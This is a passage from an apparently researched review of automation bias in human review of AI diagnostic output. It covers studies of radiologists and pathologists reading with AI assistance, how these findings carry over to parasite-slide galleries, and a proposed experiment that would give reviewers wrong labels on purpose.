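The most obvious safeguard is to have readers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray readers, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their answer. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). Deciding first therefore didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors, although they might have done worse if they had seen its answer from the start.

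In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, doctors in training also read mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI. Reading the image first preserves a record of the person's original judgment, but it doesn't necessarily keep the AI from swaying their final answer.

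AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar proposal, that radiologists record their own impression before seeing the AI's. The proposal came from a 2026 experiment in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms and 30 percent of the AI's ratings were off by one category.

In a parasite laboratory, reading the whole slide before seeing the software's results would use up the time that the software saves. A quicker method would be to hide the software's label until the reviewer has named the object in the picture. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged the object, but not that it had labelled it a hookworm egg.

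### Confidence scores, boxes and warnings

Dratsch suggested showing readers the probability of each output, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Readers in the larynx study saw a similar measure, a confidence score. All six cancers that the AI missed had low scores, which gave careful readers a warning, but the less experienced pathologists followed the AI anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low scores but haven't tested one.

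Nobody in that trial read with the AI's answer but without its score, so the trial can't show whether hiding the score would be better. Sorting a parasite gallery by score is a further problem because, if a lightly infected slide has only one egg and it is blurred, that egg may come last in its group, after a row of debris that scored higher.

The boxes in the X-ray experiment seemed to help, as missed cancers fell from 33.0 to 20.7 percent. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved effort on marked images and left readers more attention for the others. But the readings with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times. The effect of keeping the AI's results on file is more interesting for laboratories. Readers sent slightly fewer healthy patients for a scan when they believed the results would be deleted, leaving no record of their disagreement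 with the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study likewise said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

Explanations and general warnings have a mixed record. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, gave mammogram readers explanations of the AI's suggestions and showed some of them a video about AI's pitfalls. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite it as a sign that more explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Presenting the advice as human may not help either. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified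 Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

### A second reader

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what a second reader does with someone else's marks. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. They could accept a mark, remove it or add their own. The table pools both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately:

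| First reading | Second reader kept it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 201 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 32 | 20 (38%) |
| Cancer correctly marked | 303 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly left unmarked | 943 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68. They could find the 20 missed cancers because they had the whole mammogram, not just a gallery of marked areas.

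They rejected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms for large calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those for benign masses, which look more like cancer. Reviewers of stool slides would probably also find it easy to dismiss bubbles and much harder to dismiss pollen that looks like parasite eggs.

Second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, all of which had been marked by the AI rather than by a colleague. If the AI made about half of the 316 correct marks, the readers rejected about 8 percent of its correct findings. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's. Telling them that the marks came from an AI raised the share of readings with a correction from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. Wrong dismissals hardly changed (seven when they knew and six when they didn't), but with so few cases a real increase could easily go undetected.

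### Practice with known targets and feedback

Because people miss targets more often when they are rare, researchers have tried adding more of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect has resisted most earlier attempts to reduce it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets didn't improve sensitivity beyond what a second screener achieved. Inserting known positive slides may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers' errors than for preventing them.

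Feedback looks somewhat more promising. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, giving people false information about their performance was one of the two measures that reduced misses. A laboratory shouldn't deceive its staff, but it can tell them when they have dismissed a seeded egg and show them the picture again.

### Skills that people stop using

Besides automation bias, which affects decisions made while the software's answer is on the screen, reviewers might slowly lose the ability to read a slide without the software. The experiments above can't detect this loss, because they lasted only weeks or months and the readers went on with their ordinary work in between. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care with trainees, who may learn to read mammograms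 with AI from the start.

The same worry applies to a technologist who has seen thousands of cropped images of eggs but rarely searched a slide. It matters because laboratories still check doubtful objects under the microscope and need people who can read slides when the scanner fails. To measure the loss of skill, a laboratory would have to test the same people on unaided reading before the software arrives and every year afterwards, ideally alongside colleagues who don't use it. ARUP's quarterly tests of traditional identification could provide some of this data if the laboratory published the results over several years.

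### From mammograms to parasite galleries

A clear worm egg is easier to verify than a BI-RADS category. It has a known size and shape, and an expert can usually say why it is an egg, whereas radiologists often disagree about how suspicious a shadow is. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that automation bias increases as the machine's output gets harder to check. Reviewers should therefore be much harder to mislead about a typical whipworm egg than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were about a mammogram. The mammography results may be a better guide to how reviewers judge a decayed hookworm egg or a cyst whose nuclei aren't visible.

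Consistent with this, people rejected about 6 percent of correct findings in the two pathology trials and 3 of 252 (1.2 percent) in the Dutch parasite study, though 90 percent of the Dutch slides were infected.

None of the parasite studies described so far deliberately gave reviewers wrong labels. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect images of eggs and debris whose identity is certain, then show each image with the right label to some reviewers, with a wrong label to others, and with no label to the rest. The most important images would be real eggs labelled as artefacts, because a reviewer who believes such a label leaves a patient untreated.

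The team would need about 370 judgements of real eggs with each kind of label, or about 62 for each of six reviewers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 6 percent in the share of eggs rejected. If only 2.5 percent of the images showed real eggs, as in the last row of the table on screening, each reviewer would have to judge about 2,500 images per kind of label. That would take three and a half hours at the Kenyan reviewer's pace of five seconds per image.
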